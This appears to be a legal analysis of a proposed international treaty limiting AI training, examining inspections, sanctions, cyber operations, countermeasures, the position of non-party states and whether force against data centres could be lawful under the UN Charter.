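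A host could also obstruct an inspection under the MIRI draft without openly refusing it, because both the host and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to maintain lists of approved inspectors, but the draft does not specify what happens if a host rejects everyone available that day. Drafters could close this gap by requiring each party to approve a minimum number of inspectors in advance and limiting its right to reject them later.

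Two other features raise questions about how far the host's consent extends. The Council may change the annual maximum without the host's vote. A rise from 20 to 30 would be within the power the parties had granted, but a rise to 300 for one country alone would look like punishment. The draft's secrecy rules also conflict. Inspectors must pass on only information relevant to the treaty, yet the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A company in a third country could reasonably fear that its trade secrets would reach two foreign intelligence services.

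That fear has a precedent. In 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used equipment belonging to UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Those inspectors worked under Security Council resolutions, but inspectors under a treaty could misuse their access in the same way. A state that accepts inspections to detect illegal training does not agree to spying on its armed forces.

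A party that refused a lawful inspection would breach the treaty, but the other parties still could not force their way in. After mines damaged two British destroyers off Albania in 1946, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania was responsible for the damage to the ships.

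#### Researchers and whistleblowers

Governments can agree to let foreign officials interview AI researchers, but they cannot waive the researchers' own rights. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state could observe. The officials could question people who once worked on restricted subjects or who now work in "adjacent areas". Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, a figure that suggests how many people "adjacent areas" could cover.

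The draft does not specify whether a researcher may refuse to answer or bring a lawyer. Since parties must punish prohibited research, a truthful answer could lead to prison. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people facing criminal charges from having to testify against themselves, so a government that had ratified it could not simply hand over a compelled confession to prosecutors. Voluntary interviews with a lawyer present would be much safer legally, though less likely to expose cheating. Officials would also need the local government's permission to question researchers working in a non-party state.

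A state may generally decide which foreigners to admit, so it can lawfully grant whistleblowers asylum on its own territory. But in 1950 the International Court of Justice held that granting people asylum in an embassy in their own country intervenes in matters within that country's exclusive competence and needs a specific legal basis. The case concerned the Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, who took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima in January 1949. Peru did not have to give him safe passage, and he remained in the embassy until 1954.

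Besides asylum, the MIRI draft would require parties to provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. Its ban on retaliation covers restrictions on movement. These clauses could supply the legal basis that Colombia lacked, but only if the whistleblower's home state had joined the treaty. An engineer from a non-party could still find safety by reaching a party's territory, but if they got only as far as a party's embassy, the non-party would not have to let them leave the country.

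### Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans

The draft lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps to take before stronger action. A coalition could use them against both parties and non-parties. Many of these measures are what lawyers call retorsion, which needs no special justification because it is an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation. A state would need a justification, however, for any measure it had promised by treaty not to take.

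Nicaragua also complained about economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 per cent and, on 1 May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua conceded that some of these steps might be lawful on their own, but argued that together the measures violated the duty of non-interference. The International Court of Justice held, in a single sentence, that they did not violate it.

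The embargo was unlawful for another reason. A state can stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise, but the United States and Nicaragua had a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce that guaranteed freedom of commerce. Either side could end the treaty on a year's notice, and the United States gave notice only on the day it announced the embargo, so the treaty still applied. The treaty's exception for measures "necessary" for essential security interests did not cover the embargo, because Nicaragua's policies had been consistent for four years and the court saw no evidence that they had become a threat in May 1985.

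Members of an AI coalition should check the notice periods in their commercial treaties before imposing sanctions. If they had tolerated a country's training runs for years, they should also be able to explain what changed, because they would find it harder to show that an immediate embargo was necessary. Trade law would separately limit many export bans.

Many governments dispute that states are so free to use economic pressure. The General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations forbids economic measures that coerce a state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. Since 1992 the Assembly has repeatedly called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. A total embargo meant to make a country abandon its AI programme seems to fit the court's two-part test, and the court did not explain in its 1986 judgment why Nicaragua's case fell outside it. Even so, states have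 imposed sanctions too often, and for too many political purposes, for a general ban to have become customary law. Helping to lead the coalition would be awkward for China, which has long opposed sanctions that the Security Council has not approved.

Asset freezes carry more legal risk than refusals to trade. A government that freezes a foreign company's money may face claims under investment or human rights law. Freezing another state's central bank reserves may also violate state immunity, which protects states and their property from foreign courts. Lawyers disagree about whether immunity protects reserves from a freeze that a government orders without going to court.

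Visa bans are easier to defend, with a few exceptions. For example, the United States has agreed to let foreign representatives travel to UN headquarters in New York. It could refuse tourist visas to officials from a country with an illegal AI programme, but generally could not keep that country's diplomats from UN meetings.

### Satellites and spies

Observing another state from space is largely lawful without its consent. A state's sovereignty covers the airspace above its territory but not outer space, so a satellite may photograph a data centre's cooling towers, but a spy plane needs the state's permission to fly over them. The International Court of Justice found that unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua directly infringed its sovereignty.

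No general treaty bans peacetime espionage. Most governments spy, and most punish foreign spies under their own criminal law. Secretly collecting information does not usually coerce anybody, so it rarely breaches the duty of non-interference, but the method may still be unlawful. A coalition that bugged an embassy to learn about a chip order would breach diplomatic law, and agents who broke into a laboratory abroad would violate the local state's sovereignty.

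The MIRI draft is meant to give intelligence gathering a firmer legal basis. Parties agree not to interfere with one another's "national technical means" of verification or hide their activities from those means. Cold War treaties used this phrase mainly for satellites and other remote sensors. The draft's definition includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities.

Adding the word "cyber" could cause serious disputes. If China hacked a Canadian data centre to look for illegal training, Canada would argue that it could repair the weakness that let the hackers in, because the treaty protects only methods consistent with international law and hacking is not consistent with it. China could answer that the parties added the word deliberately and must have meant something by it. The drafters should either state that parties may always secure their networks or list the kinds of remote access they have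 agreed to tolerate. Neither approach would authorise spying on non-parties. The draft encourages parties to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI in those countries, but they would have only the rights that general international law already gives them.

### Cyber operations and the dispute over sovereignty

If a coalition member secretly corrupted the data in a foreign training run, and the model failed without any physical damage, many lawyers would not consider the operation a use of force. Its legality would depend partly on an unresolved question about sovereignty.

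Britain treats sovereignty as a principle from which more specific rules follow. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he could not derive from that principle any ban on cyber operations beyond the duty of non-interference. France took the opposite view in 2019, when its defence ministry described a state's cyberattack on French digital systems as a breach of sovereignty. In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, treated it as unlawful for a state to access computer systems on another's territory without authorisation. Other governments would find a breach only if the access had some harmful effect, such as a loss of function. China regards sovereignty as binding in cyberspace, while the United States has avoided a firm position.

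The Nicaragua judgment supports the French view. American flights over Nicaragua infringed its sovereignty even without an attack, which suggests that violating sovereignty is unlawful in itself. Britain's supporters can reply that airspace has its own detailed law, and that data constantly crosses borders without anyone's permission. That reply is persuasive for a brief, harmless probe of a foreign server, but much less so for a deliberate operation that destroys months of work.

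On the British view, the corrupted training run would be unlawful only if it met the two-part test. Some lawyers find coercion only where one state pressures another into a decision. By that standard, sabotage that a government mistook for a software fault would not be coercive, because the government would not have yielded to any pressure. Others think it is also coercive to take control of the matter away from the target state. The second view makes more sense here, since otherwise a state could avoid the rule by concealing what it had done.

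The sabotage must also concern a matter that the target may decide freely. A party that had accepted a training limit would not be free to exceed it, so an illegal run would not meet this condition. A non-party could point out that, in the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found no limits on a state's armaments except those the state had accepted, and argue by analogy that its level of AI is its own choice. The coalition might cite the customary duty to prevent serious harm abroad in response. If tribunals extended that duty to AI, it would require a non-party to take reasonable care, but probably not to stop at exactly 10^24 FLOP.

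Stauffacher argues that a narrow agreement on extreme risks would not meaningfully constrain any country's development, because those risks endanger every country's development. This argument gives governments a good reason to sign one, but it does not show that a state that declines has already lost its freedom to choose.

### Countermeasures

A state may sometimes answer another state's breach with a countermeasure, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, if one country broke an aviation treaty, the other might suspend some of the landing rights it had promised in return. The International Law Commission set out the usual conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often cite although they are not binding.

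A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has breached an obligation owed to it. It must normally demand compliance, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply, so it must end once that state complies and should be reversible where possible. It must not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach a peremptory norm, and it cannot excuse a breach of duties owed to third states.

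A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury. After Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia in 1992 diverted most of the river's water along their shared border into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken their treaty, but that taking so much of a shared river was a disproportionate response.

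Lawyers disagree most about which states may take countermeasures. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels in El Salvador could have justified proportionate countermeasures only by the victims, not by the United States. The International Law Commission left open whether other states may take peaceful countermeasures when a breach affects the whole international community. Estonia's president argued in 2019 that states may take countermeasures to help the victim of a cyberattack, but France rejected the idea the same year. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine, although it had not attacked them. The freeze strengthens the case for collective countermeasures, but many governments outside the West did not join in.

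Parties to an AI treaty might not need to win this argument. Under the Commission's articles, some obligations depend so heavily on everybody's compliance that a breach injures every other party. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example, and a training limit looks very similar, since each government gives up powerful AI on the understanding that the others will too. Every party could then claim to be injured by another party's illegal training run. A state outside the treaty would not be bound by the limit, so the coalition would have to show that this state had breached some other duty.

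The table compares responses to a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the MIRI draft's limit.

| Response | If a party did the training | If a non-party did the training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing visas to its officials | Generally lawful without a countermeasure | Generally lawful without a countermeasure |
| Suspending its airline's landing rights under a treaty | Probably lawful if proportionate | Unlawful unless it breached another duty |
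| Freezing its central bank's reserves | Possibly lawful if proportionate and temporary | Disputed, and hard to defend without a breach |
| Pausing the run through a cyber operation | Possibly lawful if the effects are reversible | Unlawful if sovereignty is a rule, and otherwise dependent on coercion |

The cyber operation would be hardest to keep within the limits, because data centres often serve customers in several countries. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 caused outages that disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no role in the conflict. Shutting down a whole facility to stop one training run could also harm states that had done nothing wrong, and they could demand compensation. Erasing a model would be harder to justify than pausing its training, since the owner might have no other copy.

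The MIRI draft would change these rules between its parties. A party would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, after which the Executive Council could step in. In most cases, a party would have to use this procedure before taking countermeasures. The draft also forbids reprisals and sanctions against a party that takes "measured" Protective Actions. A party whose laboratory had been sabotaged would therefore have to ask the Council to rule whether the action was justified.

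Non-parties would keep their right to respond to Protective Actions. The draft allows these actions on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to pursue superintelligence, but a countermeasure requires a breach that has already happened. If a coalition member disabled a non-party's data centre because of faulty intelligence, it could not justify the act by showing that the mistake was reasonable. It would have committed the first breach, and the non-party could take countermeasures against it.

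## States that do not join

An AI treaty could fail because one country did not join. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt on dangerous development must extend to every country, and in Article XII of their draft the parties recognise that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten them all. The companion version on the If Anyone Builds It website compares the danger of one such system in a country outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Yet under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent.

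A chapter in a commentary on the convention, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied the same idea in 1932. The Treaty of Versailles had described the old customs-free zones on the French side of the border near Geneva as out of date, and France argued that this wording had abolished them. Because Switzerland had not joined the treaty, the court held that the provision bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and France had to keep the zones.

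Some passages in the AI drafts conflict with the rule that a treaty does not bind a state without its consent. The MIRI draft permits Protective Actions against a non-party that pursues superintelligence "in violation of" its articles, but a state cannot violate articles that do not bind it. The companion version allows only parties to own or operate the most dangerous AI chips. That wording can oblige the parties not to sell such chips to a non-party such as Brazil, but it cannot make it unlawful for Brazil to keep chips it already has.

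### Accepting one duty without joining

Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention, a non-party can take on a single duty from a treaty if the parties intended the provision to bind it and it expressly accepts the duty in writing. Suppose an AI treaty offers chips to any non-party that agrees to inspections, and Brazil accepts by letter. Brazil must then admit the inspectors, but it does not have to observe the treaty's research ban. Under Article 37, Brazil and the parties must both consent to revoking or changing the duty, unless they had agreed otherwise.

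A non-party can acquire rights more easily. Under Article 36, it is presumed to assent to a right the parties meant to give it unless it objects, but it must respect any conditions on that right. For example, a treaty could give non-parties access to medical models on condition that they do not use the models to train new ones. The parties could later change or cancel this right unless they had meant to require the non-party's consent.

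These articles help only with governments that want something from the treaty. Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule can bind the others by becoming customary law.

### Freedom to arm and freedom to train

A government that refused to join would probably quote the passage on armaments in the Nicaragua judgment of 1986. The United States had argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice considered it irrelevant to assess this charge. It held that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those "accepted by the State concerned, by treaty or otherwise", and that this applies to every state.

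The analogy with AI is somewhat persuasive. If a state may freely acquire missiles, it is hard to see why it would need permission to train a model that can also design medicines. But the court was discussing the size of an army, which does harm only if a government decides to use it, and the ban on force already regulates that decision. Many researchers fear that a superintelligence could do harm without anyone deciding to use it, so a rule about use would come too late.

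The words "or otherwise" also leave room for customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the same court found no comprehensive ban on threatening or using them, but it confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. A non-party could therefore rely on the Nicaragua judgment to argue that it may develop powerful AI, but the judgment would not excuse it from taking care when doing so.

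### When a treaty rule becomes custom

The leading case on how treaty rules become custom concerned the bed of the North Sea. Under a 1958 convention, neighbouring states that could not agree on a seabed boundary had to draw it equally far from both coasts, unless special circumstances justified another line. This equidistance rule would have left West Germany with a small share of the seabed because its coast curves inward. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become custom and bound West Germany anyway.

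In the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), the judges rejected this argument by eleven votes to six. They accepted that a treaty rule can become binding on outsiders, but only if it meets these conditions:

- The provision must be capable of serving as a general rule of law.
- State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, including the practice of "specially affected" states, those with the most at stake.
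- States must follow the rule because they believe the law requires it.

The court set no minimum period. It added that very widespread and representative participation in the treaty might be enough, provided the specially affected states had joined.

The equidistance rule was weak on every point. It applied only where neighbours had not agreed otherwise, its exception for special circumstances was vague, and states could exclude it by reservation. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries, but over half the states concerned were, or soon became, parties to the convention. They were presumably applying the convention, so their conduct did not show a separate customary rule.

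A general duty not to create superintelligence before it is safe could meet the first condition, especially if the treaty allowed no reservations. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP probably could not meet it, because a technical body can change the number. The second condition is harder to meet. The specially affected states would include the United States, China and any other country with a frontier laboratory or a large chip industry. A country close to building superintelligence would be one of them, and its refusal to join would count heavily against the rule becoming custom, so custom would be least likely to bind the non-parties that most worried the coalition.

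Proving a sense of legal duty would also be difficult. The court held in 1969 that refraining from an act counts towards custom only if states refrain because they believe they must. Most non-parties to an AI treaty would instead avoid huge training runs because they lacked the chips, partly because of the treaty's export ban. The American lawyer Richard Baxter also pointed out in 1970 that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose conduct could show that its rules have become custom.

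A state can also avoid being bound by a new customary rule if it objects persistently while the rule is forming. In 2018 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary law. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in 2026 that the Trump administration had stated "many times" that it totally rejects global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams. He was objecting to bureaucracies and centralised control, so an American lawyer would need a clearer statement to show that the United States had rejected a duty to keep superintelligence from harming other countries.

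If a training limit became customary law, a party would still be bound by it after leaving the treaty. Foster likewise argues in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the United States remains bound by customary law on climate change after leaving the Paris Agreement.

### A status valid for all states

Some lawyers argue that a treaty can create a legal situation that every state must respect, even before any custom forms. They often cite an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. After Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, was murdered in Jerusalem in September 1948, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from the responsible state. Israel had not yet joined the UN and so had not accepted the Charter.

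In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could bring a claim even against a non-member. The court held that the fifty founding states, because they represented the vast majority of the international community, had the power to create an organisation that existed in law even if some non-members did not recognise it.

Supporters of this idea also point to treaties that neutralise a territory or open a canal to all ships. In 1964 Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Vienna Convention's first drafts for the International Law Commission, proposed an article on such arrangements. It would have applied only if the parties intended to create general rights and duties in the general interest, and if any state with authority over the territory took part or consented. The Commission dropped the proposal because it doubted that governments would accept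 it.

An AI treaty would fail Waldock's test for the countries that mattered, because a data centre in a non-party is on the territory of a government that has not consented. Under the 1949 opinion, non-parties might have to accept that an AI agency created by 150 states existed and could bring claims, but they would not have to obey its training limits. An agency founded only by the United States and China would have a weak claim even to recognition. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a more realistic provision. It places the duty on the parties, who promise to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the Charter, to ensure that nobody acts contrary to the treaty in Antarctica.

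### Legislation by the Security Council

The Security Council can bind states outside a treaty much faster, since nearly all of them belong to the UN. The Council usually responds to a particular crisis, but 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which imposed general duties with no end date. The resolution required all states to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' funds. Several of its duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified before the attacks.

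Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) required all states to adopt laws prohibiting private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the export of related materials. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, objected that fifteen states could not legislate for the world, but it voted for the final text. One paragraph provides that the resolution does not alter the rights and obligations of parties to the main treaties on such weapons.

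To impose similar duties on states for AI, the Council would have to find a threat to the peace, word the duties as decisions, and act within the UN's purposes and principles. Resolution 1540 is a useful precedent for the finding, because it treats the spread of certain weapons as a threat without naming a country. A similar resolution could require every state to license large data centres and punish unauthorised private training runs. Limiting governments' own laboratories would require going further than Resolution 1540.

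Critics argue that the Charter gave the Council power to deal with emergencies, and that permanent legislation lets the five governments with a veto write rules they can keep from applying to themselves. Governments have mostly complied with both resolutions, which weakens the claim that such legislation is unlawful. But the objection about the veto is serious for AI, because the United States and China could each block any limit on their own laboratories.

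The Council has discussed AI without finding that it threatens the peace. It debated the subject on 24 September 2025 under the agenda item "maintenance of international peace and security", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), but using that heading does not amount to such a finding. A year later, Kratsios told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). China called for shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

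In November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council to support common baselines for frontier AI and a multilateral risk framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council cannot turn such a framework into law unless the United States changes its position.

### The duty to prevent serious harm abroad

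Every state that hosts dangerous AI development may already have a duty not to let it cause serious harm in other states. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause injury by fumes in another state's territory, if the consequences are serious and the injury is proved by clear and convincing evidence.

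Lawyers now call the standard due diligence, meaning that a state must make its best efforts to prevent significant harm but does not have to guarantee success. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, explains in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) that the standard applies only if the state has power over the source of the risk and knows of the risk or can anticipate it.

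The International Court of Justice applied this standard in *Pulp Mills* (2010), after Uruguay authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The court held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border, and keep monitoring it once it is running. It found that Uruguay had breached its treaty duty to inform the two countries' joint river commission before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, so the mill already operating could stay open.

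#### What a host state would have to do

Uruguay's duties came mostly from a river treaty, but the International Law Commission set out similar ones for all states in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities, which are not binding. If the same standard applied to AI, a government hosting a dangerous training run would probably have to:

- require developers to get authorisation before they start, based on an assessment of possible harm abroad
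- have the model tested during training, with the legal power and practical means to stop the run
- protect the model against theft
- notify the states it might harm, and consult them on precautions.

A government could perform all these duties and still allow the run. But if it let a company proceed without an assessment, it could be in breach before any harm occurred. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had breached its duty by building a road along the San Juan River without assessing the impact, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. That ruling matters for AI because a claim over a risk of human extinction would be useful only if it were brought before the harm occurred.

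The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. They would apply more clearly to a model that helped someone make a pathogen than to one that disrupted foreign banks. The requirement that a state know about the activity could also be an obstacle. A thousand H100s running at full speed would complete 10^24 operations in about 12 days, and a government might not know that a company had used them this way. According to UNIDIR, under a 2021 report by UN experts on cyber operations, states are not expected to monitor everything that happens on networks in their territory. But other states could notify the host government of a suspicious run, and it could then no longer claim ignorance.

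#### Why uncertain probability is a problem

The Commission's definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which seems to fit superintelligence well, but it does not specify how low the probability may be. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in 100,000 still means 80,000. If governments used only this arithmetic, almost any claim of extinction risk would justify stopping a project, but they might act too late if they waited for clear and convincing evidence, as in the Trail case.

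Engineers can use past failures and tests of a dam's parts to estimate the chance that it will fail. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by large factors. Because the danger comes from a long series of advances, a government can also plausibly argue that the next training run adds very little to it.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle requires states to act despite this uncertainty. It relies on a 2011 opinion in which judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that due diligence applies where there are "plausible indications" of risk, even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. More ambitiously, the paper proposes that AI developers should have to prove their products are safe before release. It concedes that international support for shifting the burden of proof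 in this way is still too weak. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not shift the burden of proof under the river treaty at issue.

Opponents such as the American law professor John McGinnis reply that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is disputed, so regulators should wait until they know more. This is a reasonable objection to a ban, but a poor objection to an assessment, because an assessment costs little compared with a large training run and produces the knowledge McGinnis wants. Existing law therefore supports a duty to investigate and monitor much more strongly than a duty to stop.

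An AI treaty could raise the standard of due diligence even for states outside it. *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), which discusses the court's climate opinion, treats due diligence as a standard of conduct. The factors it lists for setting that standard include scientific information, a state's capabilities, the urgency of the risk, and relevant international rules and standards. If 150 states required outside testing of every large model, a non-party that required none would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

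The law may soon become clearer, because the International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Commission member Oyarzábal called due diligence "one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law" in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026).

### North Korea after the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. In it, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT. The Council also decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and comply strictly with the obligations that apply to NPT parties.

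The Council therefore did not need to settle whether the withdrawal was valid. Even if it was, and the NPT no longer bound North Korea, the resolution imposed the same duties through Article 25 of the Charter, which North Korea had accepted when it joined the UN in 1991. North Korea rejected the resolution but was still legally bound to comply.

India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 and called on both countries to stop developing such weapons, but unlike in North Korea's case, it did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. It could have used Chapter VII against them too, so its power over North Korea did not depend on that country's former membership of the NPT.

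Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as precedent for keeping a state that withdraws from their treaty subject to Protective Actions, but the two cases differ in important ways:

| | North Korea under Resolution 1718 | A state that has left the MIRI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may decide to act | The Security Council | Any party, with review by the Executive Council |
| What triggers action | A nuclear test | Credible evidence that the state is pursuing superintelligence or imminently intends to |
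| Strongest measures | Sanctions without armed force | Military operations |
| Source of the state's duty | The Charter | Unclear, because the state is no longer a party |

The precedent shows that the Security Council can still act against a state that has left a treaty, but it does not establish that the remaining parties may enforce the treaty against that state on their own authority. Any use of force would need a separate legal basis.

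The MIRI draft's rule would be stronger if it relied on the consent a state gives when it joins. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty normally has no further duty to perform it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Many investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends. An AI treaty could similarly keep its training limits binding on a party for ten years after it leaves. A former party that exceeded them would then breach a duty it had accepted, and the other parties could respond with peaceful countermeasures. The MIRI draft instead calls a state that has left a non-party and has no provision that keeps any training limit binding on it.

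Relying on the Security Council would also fail against the two most important parties, the United States and China. If either left the AI treaty and resumed large training runs, it could veto any resolution like the one the Council adopted in 2006 against North Korea, which had no veto.

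## Whether an AI treaty can authorise force

If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, Article XII of the MIRI draft would let other states sabotage or bomb its data centres. A treaty cannot make such an attack on a non-party lawful. The attackers would need Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, and training an AI model is very unlikely to count as the armed attack that self-defence requires. Parties could perhaps consent to limited force on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go.

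### What Article XII provides

In paragraph 1, Scher and colleagues base their justification on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. They add that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because the danger is so large and could develop so quickly.

Paragraph 2 permits a party to take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that a state or private group is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to try. The target may be in a party or a non-party. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state first tries other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It does not need approval from the Security Council or the treaty's own Executive Council before it attacks.

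Under paragraph 3, Protective Actions may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, and military operations to destroy AI hardware. Paragraph 4 requires the acting state to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves its commanders wide discretion. Paragraph 5 forbids using the action as a pretext for regime change, seizing resources or taking territory.

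The acting state must publish a statement when it begins the action, or as soon as security permits. Under paragraph 6, the statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the targets, set the conditions for stopping and commit the state to stop once they are met. Under paragraph 7, the action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its hardware, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed.

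Paragraph 8 rules out reprisals and sanctions against "measured" Protective Actions. It also commits the parties to the position that actions meeting the article's requirements are not aggression and do not justify using force in return. Under paragraph 9, the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state that acted unnecessarily or disproportionately, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. *Article XII*, the companion text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a duty to report each review to a conference of all the parties.

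### What the Charter allows

Bombing a foreign data centre or sending soldiers to seize its chips would plainly be a use of force, which Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids. A cyber operation that burned the building down would probably be one too. Milder sabotage may not amount to force, though it can still violate the target state's sovereignty.

The Charter's ban on force has two exceptions. Under Article 42, the Security Council can authorise military action to maintain or restore peace. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, or help another state to do so, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

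A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. It also bears the burden of explaining why the action was lawful, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses. Publishing the statement that Article XII of the MIRI draft requires would not satisfy the reporting duty, because the draft does not require the acting state to send the statement to the Council.

In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice limited the term "armed attack" to the gravest forms of force, as distinct from a mere border incident. *Article 51 and cyberspace* (Martynova, 2025) describes how lawyers apply this threshold to cyber operations. An operation may qualify if it causes death, serious injury or significant destruction, but none has yet qualified. The state claiming self-defence must prove that an armed attack took place.

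### How early a state may defend itself

Discussions of when self-defence may begin usually start with an incident from 1837. Rebels in British-ruled Canada were using an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, to bring supplies across the Niagara River. A British force crossed to the American side at night, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later insisted that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still cite Webster's words to support the requirement that defensive force be necessary, proportionate and immediate.

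Some states and lawyers read the Charter's words "if an armed attack occurs" as replacing this standard with a stricter one, under which a state must wait until an attack has begun. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American law professor, holds that pre-emptive strikes are always illegal without Security Council authorisation, according to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. Many governments in the Global South also reject self-defence against attacks that have not yet occurred, as the international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye.

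Other states, including the United States and Germany, accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They note that Article 51 calls self-defence an "inherent" right, which suggests that the Charter preserved the older customary rule. Weller (2026), in *President Trump is making the use of force the new normal*, requires that the enemy has prepared its military hardware for an immediate attack and has decided to launch it. He excludes a war that a state starts early because the military balance still favours that state.

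A third group would allow force against a danger that is still developing, especially if it involves weapons of mass destruction and the defender may not get another chance to stop it. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, attributes this position to a handful of states and experts. He objects that it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard propose an even more permissive rule, which they themselves call controversial. They would let AI systems authorise defensive action against threats that are not imminent, reasoning that such systems could predict events years ahead.

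The second view has the most support among Western governments and keeps a real limit on force. The first follows the text more closely, but it would bar a state from using force even as bombers took off to attack it. The third is by far the weakest statement of current law because few governments have accepted it.

### Whether training can be an armed attack

A training run consists of calculations inside a building and does not injure anyone or damage anything abroad, so on the strictest view it cannot be an armed attack. A government could later use the finished model to attack another country's power grid, and that might be an armed attack if the damage was serious enough.

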